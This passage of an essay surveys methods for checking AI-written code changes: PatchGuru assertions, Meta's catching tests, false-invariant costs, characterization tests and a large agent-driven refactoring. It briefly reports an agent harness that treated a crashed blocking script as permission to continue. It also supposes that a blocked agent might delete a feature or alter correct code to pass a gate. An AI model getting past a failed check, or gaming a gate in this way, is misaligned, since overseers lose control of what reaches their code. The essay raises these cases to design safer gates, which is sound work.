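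One pull request to Marshmallow, a Python library that validates data, was supposed to make the validator accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. PatchGuru's assertions required both versions to accept ordinary valid addresses and reject invalid ones, and only the new version to accept `file:///` addresses. PatchGuru then tried edge cases, including `FILE:///etc/passwd` with `FILE` in capitals, which the new version wrongly rejected. Simply comparing the two versions' behavior would have missed this bug, because the old version rejected that address too.

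PatchGuru examined 400 merged pull requests from four large Python projects, each of which changed exactly one function. It produced usable assertions for 336 of them and raised 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct (62%). In seven of the 24, the description was wrong and the code was fine. The other 17 included 12 previously unknown bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. Each pull request took about nine minutes and cost $0.07.

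The precision depended on having the model review each failed assertion and decide whether the code or the assertion was at fault. Without this review there would have been 195 warnings, of which an estimated 13% were correct. Eight of the 15 remaining false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, some of which broke preconditions that the real callers always satisfy. Inferring those preconditions first would make this kind of check more accurate.

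PatchGuru assumes that the old function was correct, and it can't yet handle a change that spans several functions. Nobody knows how many bugs it missed. It still comes closest to steps 5 and 6, although it ran after the projects had merged the changes.

### Asking engineers at Meta

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that exist for only one change. Each test passes on the old code and is meant to fail on the new code, so a failure reveals a difference in behaviour that may be a bug.

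In the better of two methods, a language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, then lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For each risk, it creates a mutant of the old code that contains the mistake, and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% when the tests were generated without knowledge of the change.

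Most of these failures reflect intended changes, so language models and rules filter them first. One rule treats any difference as suspicious if the change's stated purpose was to tidy the code without changing its behaviour. The team then asked engineers whether each of 41 differences was intended. Eight were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

Only about one message in five pointed to a real bug, but the engineers said they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the timing and wording of the question. The engineer has just written the change and doesn't have to read a test. A question like "This expression used to be true and is now false; is that expected?" is easy to answer, whereas one about the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer. They conclude that a team can tolerate more false alarms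 if each one is quick to dismiss.

The system examines only changes that another model classifies as risky, and 41 messages is a small sample. When an agent writes the code, the person asked may not know the answer as readily.

### What false invariants cost

A gate that blocks changes is much more sensitive to false invariants. Suppose it checks 40 inferred invariants, of which 86% are true, the precision that RepoNorm achieved for its norms. Suppose also that a sound change has a 10% chance of breaking any given false one. For each invariant, the chance that it is false and the change breaks it is 0.14 × 0.10, or 0.014. If these events are independent, the chance that a sound change breaks at least one false invariant is

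1 − (1 − 0.014)^40 ≈ 0.43

The gate would wrongly stop about 43% of sound changes. The table repeats the calculation for other sources of candidates, using the precision that Arvan and colleagues measured for Daikon and their own tool, Oca, on real projects.

| Source of the invariants | Share that are false | Sound changes stopped, 10 invariants | Sound changes stopped, 40 invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
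| Daikon | 76% | 55% | 96% |
| Oca | 18% | 17% | 52% |
| RepoNorm | 14% | 13% | 43% |
| A nearly perfect list | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The 10% is an assumption that nobody has measured. At 2%, invariants with RepoNorm's precision would stop 11% of changes instead of 43%, and at 30% they would stop 82%. False invariants about the same piece of code also tend to break together, which would lower the share of changes stopped but produce several alarms at once. The closest measurement is the 23% of correct patches that the cruder rule rejected in the Invalidator study.

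Suppose that one change in ten breaks an invariant and the gate catches all of those. Of 100 changes, it would correctly stop 10 and wrongly stop about 39 of the 90 sound ones, so about a fifth of its stops would be right. That is close to the rate at Meta. A blocked agent may also change correct code to satisfy the false rule, or delete the feature that triggered the block.

Asking takes much less time. A sound change would break 0.56 false invariants on average, so at three minutes per question, the questions for 100 sound changes would take someone less than three hours. Asking an owner to confirm all 40 candidates in advance would waste time, because a typical change breaks fewer than one. An agent should ask beforehand only if the answer affects how it writes the code, as in the Tiktoken case, and otherwise wait until a check fails. The gate could then block only changes that break invariants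 an owner has confirmed. The project would save each answer for later changes, so the number of questions should fall over time.

### Characterization tests, and the objection that they freeze accidents

An easy, long-used way to protect code that nobody fully understands is to run it on many inputs, record the results, and treat any later difference as a failure. Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, traces the idea of these characterization tests to a 2004 book by Michael Feathers. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) describes how to turn such tests into constraints that every later change by an agent must satisfy. The method in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) similarly accepts a Java translation of a COBOL program only if it produces the same outputs as the original.

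Comparing new behaviour with old exposes damage that agents cause. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026), five language models each updated 100 old WordPress files to a newer version of PHP, with instructions to preserve their behaviour. Before any update, 83 of the files still behaved correctly under the new version. After the best model's update, at most 59 did, and most of the losses were in files that had not needed any change.

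Those numbers also show a weakness of the method, since an agent that did nothing would have beaten every model. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that leaving a program unchanged preserves its behaviour but doesn't tidy the code. A gate therefore needs a separate check that the change achieves its purpose.

The main objection to such a gate is that it preserves accidental behaviour. *Managing the Stochastic* acknowledges that the recorded behaviour may include bugs. If a project turned every regularity in its code into a rule, nobody could reorder a list or fix a wrong result without a dispute. *AgentModernize* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by taking the expected results from an inferred specification instead of the old code. But a model inferred that specification partly from the old code, so it can still include accidental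 behaviour.

PatchGuru's three kinds of assertion suggest a better answer. If whoever makes a change declares which behaviour should differ, the gate only has to flag undeclared differences. The bookshop that doesn't need its orders in sequence could declare that the sequence will vary, and the gate would let the change through. This works only if agents don't declare a difference merely because their code produces one, so somebody should check the declarations for important code.

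A gate can also fail without anyone noticing. Fawcett built a tool to record an application's interface before an agent rebuilds the application, and to block the agent from breaking certain rules. Fawcett later discovered that one of the blocking scripts had crashed every time it ran, and that the agent software had treated the crash as permission to continue. A project should therefore test its gate regularly with a change known to be bad.

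### One refactoring of a 717,000-line program

The closest thing to a trial of the whole procedure is a single case in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), which reports a change to a 717,725-line coding agent that runs inside the VS Code editor. Much of the code relied on the invariant that a panel stays open while the AI request in it is running. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it later without losing any of the answer, so the invariant had to be removed, along with everything that assumed it.

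The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, first wrote a specification of the change. Over the next 14 sessions, it compared the specification with the code and corrected the specification about 85 times. It then wrote the code and fixed the compilation errors and failing unit tests. In another 17 sessions, it compared the code with the specification and made 116 more corrections, all before anyone ran the program. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the first run or in about thirty later sessions, and the existing unit tests passed.

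The first specification listed 110 files, the last one listed 160, and the agent changed 189, so a single attempt to find everything the change affected would have missed many of the files. The number of problems found in each audit of the code didn't fall steadily either. The fifth audit found only 2, but the eighth found 13. After five audits that found 3 or 4 each, the fifteenth found 10. The last two found none, which was Abenhaïm's rule for stopping. Since earlier low counts were followed by higher ones, two empty audits are encouraging but don't prove that no problems remained.

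One case assessed by its author is weak evidence that the method works in general. Abenhaïm wrote the program, owns the company that sells the agent, made the change and judged the result. The code is not public, and nobody tried the same task with a different method, so the agent might have done as well with three audits. About 25 of the 201 corrections are estimates because some records were lost, and the total includes ambiguities in the specification as well as faults. Abenhaïm states most of these limitations and has published the session logs.

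The procedure also differed from the six steps because the agent audited a specification of new behaviour but didn't list invariants with evidence for each. The owner was the program's only developer, which made step 4 unusually easy. Still, the case suggests that repeated comparison with the real code can uncover dependencies that a first reading misses. It also shows why a gate must allow an owner to retire an invariant, since a rule preserving every existing invariant would have prevented this change.

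### Should people or agents settle the open questions?

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main problem with AI-written code is the gap between what users mean and what programs do. Lahiri wants AI to translate users' informal wishes into conditions that a computer can check, which could range from a few tests for the most ambiguous cases to a full specification with a proof. Somebody must also check the conditions, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally decide whether they are right.

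Lahiri's best evidence that users can do this with little effort is TiCoder, a system that generates several programs for one request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri lists changes to existing software as an unsolved problem, because the intent includes everything the old code already does for its users, as well as the request.

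In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review because they produce code faster than people can review it, and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change, but would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

The evidence on human review partly supports Monperrus. The 12 unknown bugs that PatchGuru found had all passed both human review and the projects' tests. But in the same study, the review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave 23 warnings on 40 randomly chosen pull requests, and only 2 were correct. Codex was running the small model GPT-5-mini, so a stronger reviewer would probably do better. Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using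 several different models.

But adding more reviewers doesn't help when none of them knows the relevant fact, such as the medical supplier's promise to the hospitals. Lahiri is therefore right that people should make the final decision about intent, and Monperrus is right that people shouldn't have to read every change. The six steps fit both views because agents would search, test and compare, and a person would answer the few questions that the evidence doesn't settle.

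### Industries that already record assumptions

Parts of such a gate are already routine in industries where software failures can kill people. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, defines a derived requirement as one that goes beyond the system's own requirements or cannot be traced directly to one of them. Developers have to record why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

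ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a component without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier has to write down its assumptions of use, for example about the temperature range or how quickly the rest of the car reacts to a fault. Whoever builds the component into a car has to check that those assumptions hold in that car.

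Ariane 5 lacked that check. The two standards cover steps 3 and 4 of the gate more strictly than most software teams would accept. But developers can record an assumption only if they know they are making it. Inference could add conditions that nobody had thought to write down.
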